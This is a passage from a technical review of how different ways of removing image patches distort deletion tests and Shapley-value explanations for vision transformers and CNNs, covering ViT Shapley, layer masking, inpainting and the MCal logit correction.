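Poolpol and colleagues treat the wider separation under attention masking as a sign of a more reliable test. The separation is also wider when measured in standard errors. If the scores are treated as independent, the gap between the random ranking and the best method is slightly less than two standard errors with black fill, about seven with the scan's minimum and about nine with attention masking.

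A test that can't distinguish any explanation from a random one is useless, so this is a good reason to reject fills of −10. It is a much weaker reason to trust the mask with the widest gap, because a test could separate methods very well without running the network, for example by scoring explanations on how close their top patches are to the centre of the image.

With attention masking, Grad-SAM is clearly better than a random ranking in the deletion test, at 0.412 against 0.512, but not in the insertion test, where it scores 0.525 against 0.505 and the confidence intervals overlap widely. GradCAM does well on both tests, with an insertion score of 0.637.

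To validate a deletion test, researchers need explanations whose relative quality they know in advance. They can train a network to rely on a planted marker, such as the red marker Nagarajan and colleagues added to their animal pictures. A good test should then rank explanations that highlight the marker above those that miss it. Researchers can also explain one network and run the test on another.

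### Borrowed explanations

Jain and colleagues took the second approach with a top-k test, which removes the k highest-ranked patches and counts how many images keep their original label. For each network, they compared four rankings: its own LIME explanation, that of a network with the same architecture but a different random seed, that of the other architecture, and a random ranking. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the tokens for ViT-S.

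On ResNet-50, deletion changed the labels at about the same rate under all four rankings. On ViT-S, deletion changed them fastest under the ranking from the network's own explanation, followed by the ranking from the second ViT-S. Deletion under the ResNet's ranking or the random ranking changed few labels.

The second ViT-S is the most useful part of the design because its explanation came from the same architecture and the same token dropping as the first network's own explanation. Masking therefore can't explain why the first network's own explanation did better, and the test must have picked up something specific to that network. The ResNet's explanation is a weaker control because both the network and the mask differ.

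Jain and colleagues attribute the tie on ResNet-50 to missingness bias in the test, because black squares change the labels regardless of which patches they cover. Their earlier result, that labels flipped quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, supports this. But the LIME explanations may also have been poor, because sampling error could account for much of their ranking. If all four rankings were nearly random, even a perfect test would fail to distinguish them.

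Training on images with half the patches missing made the rankings distinguishable on the ResNet, and its own explanation came first. This doesn't show whether the explanations or the test had been at fault before, because retraining changed both the network that produced the explanations and the one used in the test. It would help to run the test on the original ResNet, with black fill, using a ranking that starts with a few patches known to matter. If that ranking did no better than a random one, the test would be at fault.

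### ViT Shapley's scores

The best-known deletion scores for Shapley values in vision transformers come from Covert and colleagues. Their method, ViT Shapley, trains a second transformer to output the Shapley values of all 196 patches in one pass. They report that it is about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 model runs. These are some of their results for the true class of 1,000 ImageNette photographs:

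| Explanation | How it removes patches | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | Attention masking | 0.691 | 0.985 |
| LRP | It removes none | 0.779 | 0.967 |
| RISE | Pixels set to zero | 0.860 | 0.977 |
| Leave-one-out | Pixels set to zero | 0.917 | 0.969 |
| SmoothGrad | It removes none | 0.942 | 0.947 |
| Random | – | 0.951 | 0.951 |

LRP passes the class score backwards through the layers, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. RISE scores each patch by the average prediction over random masks that leave the patch visible. The gap between ViT Shapley and the best other method was larger on the X-rays in MURA, where ViT Shapley had a deletion score of 0.307, compared with 0.537 for the best other method and 0.847 for a random ranking.

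The test removed patches by attention masking in the fine-tuned surrogate. ViT Shapley had an advantage because it was trained to predict Shapley values for the same model and mask, while the RISE and leave-one-out scores were computed with a different kind of removal.

The mismatch probably matters little for leave-one-out, which removes a single patch at a time, because most removal methods gave similar predictions under light masking. Its poor score more likely comes from redundancy between patches. The mismatch is more likely to affect RISE, whose masks hide about half the patches. RISE also used only 2,000 masks per image, so its score may reflect noise as well as the mismatch.

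Covert and colleagues also ran a version of the test with a separate evaluator, a model trained from the start on images with patches masked. ViT Shapley again did best, so its lead doesn't depend on quirks of the surrogate it learned to explain. But the evaluator is also trained to make the best guess from the visible patches, so the test still uses the same definition of absence. The test doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate for the original classifier, which had no such training.

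Another of their measures, faithfulness, depends heavily on the number of missing patches. It is computed by removing random sets of patches of every size and correlating the drop in probability with the sum of the removed patches' scores. On ImageNette, ViT Shapley reaches 0.711 and SmoothGrad reaches 0.703, although SmoothGrad's deletion score is close to random. This is probably because removing more patches lowers the probability and also increases the sum for any explanation with mostly positive scores. An explanation that gave every patch the same positive score could therefore do well.

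The results for the wrong classes fit this explanation. Removing patches from a photograph of a church tends to raise the probability of the other nine classes. SmoothGrad's correlation for those classes is −0.683, while ViT Shapley, whose scores can be negative, reaches 0.672. A measure called sensitivity-n avoids this problem by comparing only sets of the same size.

### Leaked positions

ROAR, the retraining test that Izzo and colleagues used on tabular data, avoids testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. If the explanation identified the important patches, a new network should classify poorly even when those patches are masked in its training images as well as its test images.

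When Covert and colleagues retrained a transformer in this way on ImageNette, deleting the patches chosen by several other methods lowered its accuracy more than deleting those chosen by ViT Shapley. The researchers suspect that the shape of the region ViT Shapley deleted revealed the class. For example, deleting the patches that precisely cover a church tower leaves a tower-shaped hole, which the retrained network can learn to recognise.

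Such a leak can easily occur with this procedure because Covert and colleagues chose the patches by explaining each image's true class, in both the training and test images. The pattern of holes therefore depended on the label that the new network had to predict. A precise explanation can do worse in this test than a vague one because its holes reveal more about that label.

They then retrained the network without positional embeddings. It could still detect how many patches were missing, but not where. ViT Shapley now lowered the accuracy fastest when only a few patches were missing. This is consistent with the leak, although the change also prevents the network from using the arrangement of the visible patches. This remedy isn't available for convolutional networks, which have no positional embeddings to remove.

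### A score moved between tests

Su and Luo (2026) present BiCAM, a gradient method for vision transformers, in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. To evaluate it, they set patches to zero one by one, once from least to most important and once in the opposite order. Their faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two curves, so it is unrelated to the correlation of the same name. They leave ViT Shapley out of the comparison because it "achieves only 0.294" on ImageNette, while BiCAM scores 0.382 on ImageNet.

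They don't say where the 0.294 comes from, but it equals the difference between ViT Shapley's insertion and deletion scores in the original paper, 0.985 − 0.691. The two calculations are equivalent because removing the least important patches first produces the same images as inserting the most important ones first, in reverse order.

The same subtraction gives the other methods' scores in the original experiment, and two of them also appear in Su and Luo's comparison:

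| Explanation | ImageNette, attention masking in the surrogate | ImageNet, zero fill |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.058 | 0.269 |
| LRP | 0.188 | 0.340 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.294 | Not tested |
| BiCAM | Not tested | 0.382 |

The score of 0.294 was the highest of the eleven methods in its experiment. LRP scored 0.152 higher in the second experiment than in the first, and attention rollout (which combines the attention weights of all layers) scored 0.211 higher. Both differences are larger than the 0.088 gap between BiCAM and ViT Shapley, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two is better.

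The change of mask could explain the difference. The surrogate had been trained to handle missing patches, and its probabilities stayed high until almost all patches were removed. For LRP, the two curves averaged 0.967 and 0.779 with the surrogate, a gap of 0.188, and 0.514 and 0.174 with zero fill, a gap of 0.340. But the second experiment also used 1,000 classes instead of ten and a model without the same fine-tuning. More classes alone could make predictions less stable, so the published figures don't isolate the effect of the mask.

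Su and Luo had a better reason for leaving ViT Shapley out of another comparison, since its explainer could not scale to 1,000 classes. That reason doesn't apply to ImageNette. Comparing BiCAM and ViT Shapley there on the same model, once with zero fill and once with attention masking, would be fair and would show how much the mask affects the results.

### Dropping tokens in the test

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, test explanations by removing patches' tokens while keeping the position codes of the rest. They give three reasons for not painting patches black instead. Painting doesn't change a patch that is already black, and it can add artefacts to the image. Both problems also affect Shapley values. The third reason is specific to transformers. A network may store intermediate results in some patches' tokens, and it can still do so when those patches are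 painted black.

The scratchpad argument can also count against dropping tokens. If a network stores information in the token of an empty patch of sky, dropping that token lowers the score even though the sky's appearance had no effect on it. An explanation that correctly assigned the sky no importance would then do worse on the deletion test. Dropping a token measures how much the network's output depends on that token, whereas filling the patch measures how much it depends on the patch's content, mixed with the effects of the fill itself.

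Mehri and colleagues use the original classifiers without fine-tuning them on missing patches. Their score is 100 minus the average percentage of images that keep their predicted label. For a ViT-Base on ImageNet, a random ranking scores 26.5 and the explanations score between 33.3 and 63.9, so the test separates every method from random without a surrogate. However, an untuned network may respond badly to short sequences of tokens. Mehri and colleagues don't report the same test with black fill, so these results support dropping tokens as a workable method but don't show that it is better than black fill.

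### Inpainting object parts

*Inpainting the Gaps* (Badisa and Channappayya, 2024) uses a deletion test that removes whole object parts in order of importance and replaces them with plausible background generated by a model called MI-GAN. The images come from PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlines drawn around parts of the objects, such as an animal's head or legs. Inpainting a wing can also remove its outline, which a black patch of the same shape would still show.

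Badisa and Channappayya's test measures how the network responds to an image with a part missing, such as an animal without a head. They rejected two inpainting models, LaMa and ZITS, because these restored missing parts. Their test therefore differs from the conditional average, which would require a model to fill the gap with whatever usually appears there, often restoring the head. Their definition of absence is reasonable, but it can still produce an image unlike any in the training data.

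A standard ViT-Base produced better logits with inpainting than with masking, but the choice made little difference for transformers pretrained with DINO or MAE. Badisa and Channappayya attribute the small difference to pretraining on partial views or patches. If they are right, the choice of mask may matter less in deletion tests of newer models with similar pretraining.

They also report that Beyond Intuition, an explanation method that did very well in tests with masked pixels, no longer had a clear lead when the pixels were inpainted, and conclude that masking had favoured some methods. Their main tables contain only the inpainted results, so the tables don't show how much the ranking changed. The differences between methods are also small. When the most important parts are removed first, the average accuracy of ViT-Base is between 22.3% and 24.0% for all the explanations.

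The tables contain no random ranking, but comparing the two orders of removal partly makes up for this. A random ranking should give the same average accuracy in both orders. A useful explanation should give higher accuracy when the least important parts are removed first. On ViT-Base, accuracy is 1.1 to 4.6 percentage points higher in that order. On the MAE model, the difference ranges from 6.0 points for Beyond Intuition to −4.7 for a class activation map, a relative of GradCAM. The negative difference means that the class activation map's ranking was worse than random.

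## Ways to reduce the distortion

A convolutional network can't drop patches, but software can keep a removed region out of most of the network's computation. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) introduces a technique for this called layer masking.

### Layer masking

The software passes both the image and a mask marking the visible cells through the network. Before each layer, it sets the hidden cells to zero, then fills a strip just inside the hidden area with averages of neighbouring cells. The strip is at least as wide as the layer's filter. In a row with the values 8, 8, hidden, hidden, hidden, 2, 2, the two outer hidden cells become 8 and 2 in the first pass, and the middle one becomes 5 in the second. A filter that crosses the border therefore covers a gradual transition instead of a sharp edge.

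The layer then runs as usual, and the software updates the mask, marking an output cell as visible if its window contained at least one visible cell. This rule alone would shrink a hole by one cell on every side at each 3×3 filter. A ResNet also repeatedly adds a block's input to its output, and the software then keeps only the cells visible in both, which slows the shrinking. Just before classification, ResNet-50 averages each feature over all positions, and layer masking restricts this average to the visible ones.

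Layer masking meets both conditions for a subset extension, because the hidden pixels never enter the network and an image with nothing hidden gets its ordinary score. It needs no retraining and can remove regions of any shape. If every region is hidden, no positions are left to average, so v(∅) needs a separate definition. The strip is still a fill made of values copied from the surroundings, so a smooth region inside a larger smooth area may get too little credit, as it does with blur.

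Balasubramanian and Feizi compared layer masking with black fill and with grey fill (the ImageNet mean) in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They removed regions step by step and averaged the accuracy over the whole course from full to empty image:

| Regions and order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patches, random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| 16×16 patches, most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
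| Superpixels, random | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
| Superpixels, most salient first | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.294 |

With black or grey fills, removing the most salient patches first reduced accuracy less than removing random ones, although it should reduce it more. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the arrangement of the removed patches, because scattered squares resemble a maze and salient patches tend to form one connected block. Both orders remove the same number of patches at each step, so a fill effect that depends only on that number can't explain the reversal. The reversal is therefore better evidence than the prediction tests of Jain and colleagues that a fill can change the ranking of patches. With layer masking, removing salient patches first reduces accuracy more, as expected.

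Most of layer masking's improvement over grey fill comes from the strip. Averaged over all region types and removal orders, accuracy was 0.440 with grey fill and 0.560 with layer masking, but only 0.450 when the software left the strip at zero. This suggests that artificial edges cause much of the distortion in this network.

### Mask shape and LIME

A mask's shape can also reveal the object it hides. A pair of sunglasses blacked out along its outline still looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked whole objects along their outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers the same amount of the image but no longer has the object's shape.

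Layer masking gave lower average accuracy than black or grey fill when it hid the object, and higher average accuracy with the rearranged mask. Its general robustness could explain the higher accuracy but not the lower, because a more robust method would be expected to keep more images correctly classified. The network therefore seems to have relied less on the shape of the masked region under layer masking.

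For some classes, a fill causes classification errors instead of helping the network. With black fill, the network often misclassified prairie grouse as black grouse. Both effects matter for Shapley explanations that use superpixels, because superpixel borders tend to follow the outlines of objects.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared LIME explanations, not Shapley values, on 512 images. After they greyed out the 20 highest-ranked patches, accuracy was 0.701 for explanations made with black fill, 0.609 for grey and 0.334 for layer masking, where lower is better. Testing with grey should have favoured the grey explanations, so layer masking's lead isn't an artefact of using the same mask for explanation and testing. Part of the lead may come from reduced noise, though, because they fitted about 200 weights to only 500 masked copies of each image, and steadier predictions make such a fit more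 reliable.

Layer masking's advantage over grey fill also depends on how the network was trained. Several popular augmentation methods paste grey areas into training images. A ResNet-50 trained this way had an average accuracy under random patch removal of 0.723 with grey fill and 0.605 with layer masking. Layer masking still reduced the influence of the mask's shape for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths, but grey fill may disturb the predictions less in convolutional networks trained with modern recipes.

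### Inpainting

Layer masking invents only a narrow strip. Inpainting invents the whole missing region, with a generative model that fits new content to the visible part. If q is the distribution from which the model draws its completions, the value function is approximately

$$\hat v(S)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} f\bigl(x_S;\,z^{(m)}\bigr),\qquad z^{(m)}\sim q(\,\cdot\mid x_S)$$

Averaging the classifier's output over enough draws from q gives the conditional average if q matches the real distribution of images. Shapley values are linear in the game, so one fresh draw per coalition still gives the right values on average, but with more noise.

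Completions must be realistic and also occur in the right proportions. In the earlier snout example, the breed's probability was 0.9 with an owner and 0.5 without. If 60% of the photographs show an owner, the conditional average is 0.74. An inpainter that always paints the most likely completion adds an owner every time, so the estimate is 0.9 instead.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added an inpainter to three explanation methods other than the Shapley value. They report more plausible images, better scores for object localisation and deletion, and less sensitivity to the methods' settings. The results held on ImageNet and on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, with a different classifier and inpainter for each. More realistic masked images can thus improve explanations as measured by the usual tests,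 but those tests don't show whether the inpainter restored the content it was supposed to remove.

Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that when a dog's snout is masked, an inpainter may paint a new one if a snout is the most likely content for that region. The network then scores a dog with a complete face. Two of the inpainters that Badisa and Channappayya tried did restore missing parts in this way.

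To see how much credit this can move, suppose an image has 64 regions and the network's logit is 7 if its input contains a snout and 1 otherwise. The inpainter restores the snout when, and only when, more than half of the other regions are visible. Revealing the real snout then adds 6 in about half of the coalition sizes and nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is about 3 instead of 6. The other 63 regions share the remaining 3, about 0.05 each, because they help the inpainter restore the snout. This is correct for the conditional average, but misleading for someone who wants to know which pixels the network uses.

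Inpainters also work poorly when little of the image remains. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to replace highly ranked patches with content from the classifier's second most likely class. It stops at 50% of the image, because beyond that the model often just adds another object. This failure might be rarer if the model weren't steered towards a particular class. But about half the weight in a Shapley value falls on images with more than half their regions missing, so an inpainter needs to work beyond that point.

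Choosing a generative model also doesn't determine which average v(S) represents. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) computes Shapley values and pairwise interactions for a network that predicts lung cancer risk, using a diffusion model to change only the hidden parts of the scan. It defines v(S) as the marginal average, in which the replacement doesn't depend on what is visible. An ordinary inpainter uses the visible parts to fill in the hidden ones, so researchers need to specify both the generative model and the average it is meant to estimate.

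### Correcting the logits

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, by Sridhar, Xue and Wong, leaves both the masked image and the network alone and corrects the output. The method, MCal, takes the vector z of logits for a masked image and applies an affine map:

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

Here W is a square matrix with one row per class, and b is a vector of offsets. The software fits both on pairs of whole and masked images, so that the corrected prediction for the masked image matches the network's top class for the whole one. With four classes there are 20 numbers to fit, which took at most five seconds in Sridhar and colleagues' timing experiments. They recommend fitting a separate map for each share of missing patches, and for each masked image they use the map whose share is closest.

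MCal's loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. But its target for the top class is always 1, whatever the original probability was, which pushes its predictions towards certainty. A surrogate instead learns the average of the original probabilities.

The linear form also limits what MCal can do for a Shapley explanation. Suppose v(S) is a logit and one map corrects all coalitions. By linearity,

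$$\phi_i(R(z))_c=\sum_d W_{cd}\,\phi_i(z_d)$$

where c and d are classes. The corrected heatmap for a class is a weighted sum of the original heatmaps for all classes, and b has no effect. If black patches make a network favour "healthy" over "tumour" by 2 logits, adding 2 to the tumour logit may correct many labels without changing any Shapley value. With a separate map for each share of missing patches, differences between the offsets are a count-only effect, which shifts all regions equally. Only differences between the matrices can go beyond this. Probabilities are not linear in the logits, so there the offsets can change the ranking.

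### The three image datasets

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on whole images:

$$\text{bias}=D_{KL}\bigl(\text{class frequencies, masked}\,\|\,\text{class frequencies, whole}\bigr)$$

For two equally common classes and natural logarithms, a value of 0.15 means the predictions shifted from 50/50 to about 77/23, and 0.009 means they shifted to about 57/43.

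They tested ViT-B/16 on brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis), with between none and 15/16 of each image missing. These are the values that Sridhar and colleagues report:

| Dataset | Zero fill | Mean fill | Retraining | Attention masking | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.00067 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
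| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |

The mean is taken over the dataset. Retraining consists of fine-tuning the network on images in which each patch is missing with probability one half. Attention masking uses the network without fine-tuning.

MCal has the lowest value on two datasets, and retraining does on the third. The comparison gives MCal an advantage, because it uses a different map for each share of missing patches, while the retrained network was trained mostly on half-masked images. With a single map, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Mean fill was better than zero fill on the chest X-rays and much worse on the breast tissue, so again neither fill is reliably better.

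The table gives no confidence intervals, but the results for temperature scaling, another method tested, give a rough idea of the noise. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, which can't change the top class, so its bias should equal that of the uncorrected network. The reported values are 0.116, 0.165 and 0.186, all within 0.005 of those for zero fill, and MCal's improvement is far larger than these differences.

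A low bias doesn't show that individual predictions are right. If masking changed the predictions for 50 tumour scans to "healthy" and for 50 healthy scans to "tumour", all 100 predictions would be wrong, but the bias would be zero. Accuracy would reveal these errors, but the paper describes it inconsistently. According to the text, MCal improves accuracy at every level of masking, but according to the caption of the corresponding graph, the accuracies are comparable.

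A bias of zero is also not always the right target. If 60% of scans are healthy and a mask hides everything informative, the best guess is "healthy" for every scan, which gives a bias of 0.51. A network could lower this only by guessing "tumour" for some scans without evidence.

Sridhar and colleagues also report that LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scans improved. To test this, they kept only the highest-ranked patches visible and measured how far the predicted class's score fell. Because the corrected model responds less to masking, its explanations could score better on this test even if the rankings were no better.

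It is also unclear how well MCal would work with many classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each map has just over a million parameters and can overfit. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a diagonal W, which rescales each logit separately. But an existing calibration method of that form had biases of 0.127, 0.202 and 0.166 on three datasets, only slightly better than no correction on one and worse on the other two.

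### Attention masking in 2022 and 2026

In the table, attention masking reduced the bias relative to zero fill by 12% on the chest X-rays and 18% on the breast tissue, and increased it on the brain scans. Jain and colleagues had found in 2022 that a vision transformer with dropped tokens was much less biased than a ResNet with black patches. The measures can't explain the difference. If K classes are equally common on whole images, as they roughly are in ImageNet, then

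$$D_{KL}=\log K-\text{entropy of the masked predictions}$$

so the newer measure is the older one turned upside down.

The results conflict less when both comparisons use a transformer. The 2022 results don't show how much better dropping tokens worked than black patches within the transformer, so the gain may have been small there too.

The medical images may also leave less to gain. Brain scans already contain large black areas, so black patches may disturb the network less than they would in a photograph. One of the four classes is "no tumour", a reasonable guess when the tumour is hidden, and no removal method can prevent that loss of information. Hiding the tumour doesn't fully explain the shift towards "healthy", because Sridhar and colleagues observed it even when they avoided masking the centre of the scan, where tumours are most likely.

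Training and the amount of masking also affect the distortion. The averages in the table include images with up to 15/16 missing, and Covert and colleagues found attention masking without fine-tuning unreliable under heavy masking. Sridhar and colleagues say it isn't known how the bias depends on the variability of the dataset and the architecture. The obvious next experiment would be to repeat their comparison on ImageNet with the same transformer.

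### Explaining an altered model

A drawback of retraining, surrogates and calibration is that the explanation describes the altered model. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that a retrained network is only a surrogate and may not help interpret the original. Badisa and Channappayya raise the same objection to ROAR, and Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. By contrast, *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that fixed baselines and marginal averages can explain the original black box without significant modification.

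A surrogate scores a coalition using different weights from the original network's, and the original may not behave that way on any input. Every Shapley explanation has to extend the model to images with missing regions, so filling those regions with black is also a choice, but the original network does compute the score for the blacked-out image.

Two models can agree on all realistic data while using different inputs, as the linear models in the copied-feature example do. Those models differ only on inputs where x₂ doesn't copy x₁. This weakens another defence of surrogates, that they reproduce the original's predictions on whole images. Researchers could run a similar check on photographs by replacing a dog's owner with someone from another picture, then comparing the original's and the surrogate's predictions. Agreement on such edited images would be better evidence than agreement on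 ordinary ones.

Fine-tuning can teach a network to infer hidden content from other patches, whereas MCal can't learn new visual features because it receives only the frozen network's logits. Anyone can inspect MCal's matrix W to see how it mixes the classes. When MCal uses a single map and the explanation is of logits, the Shapley values of the original and corrected models differ only by that mixing. The objection is therefore weaker for MCal than for a surrogate, but working only from logits also limits how much MCal can repair.

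The objection doesn't apply if the altered model is the one people use. If a hospital's network is still accurate on whole scans after fine-tuning on masked images, the hospital could deploy that network and explain its predictions directly. But someone auditing another company's classifier can't replace it, so a surrogate's heatmap remains indirect evidence about that classifier.
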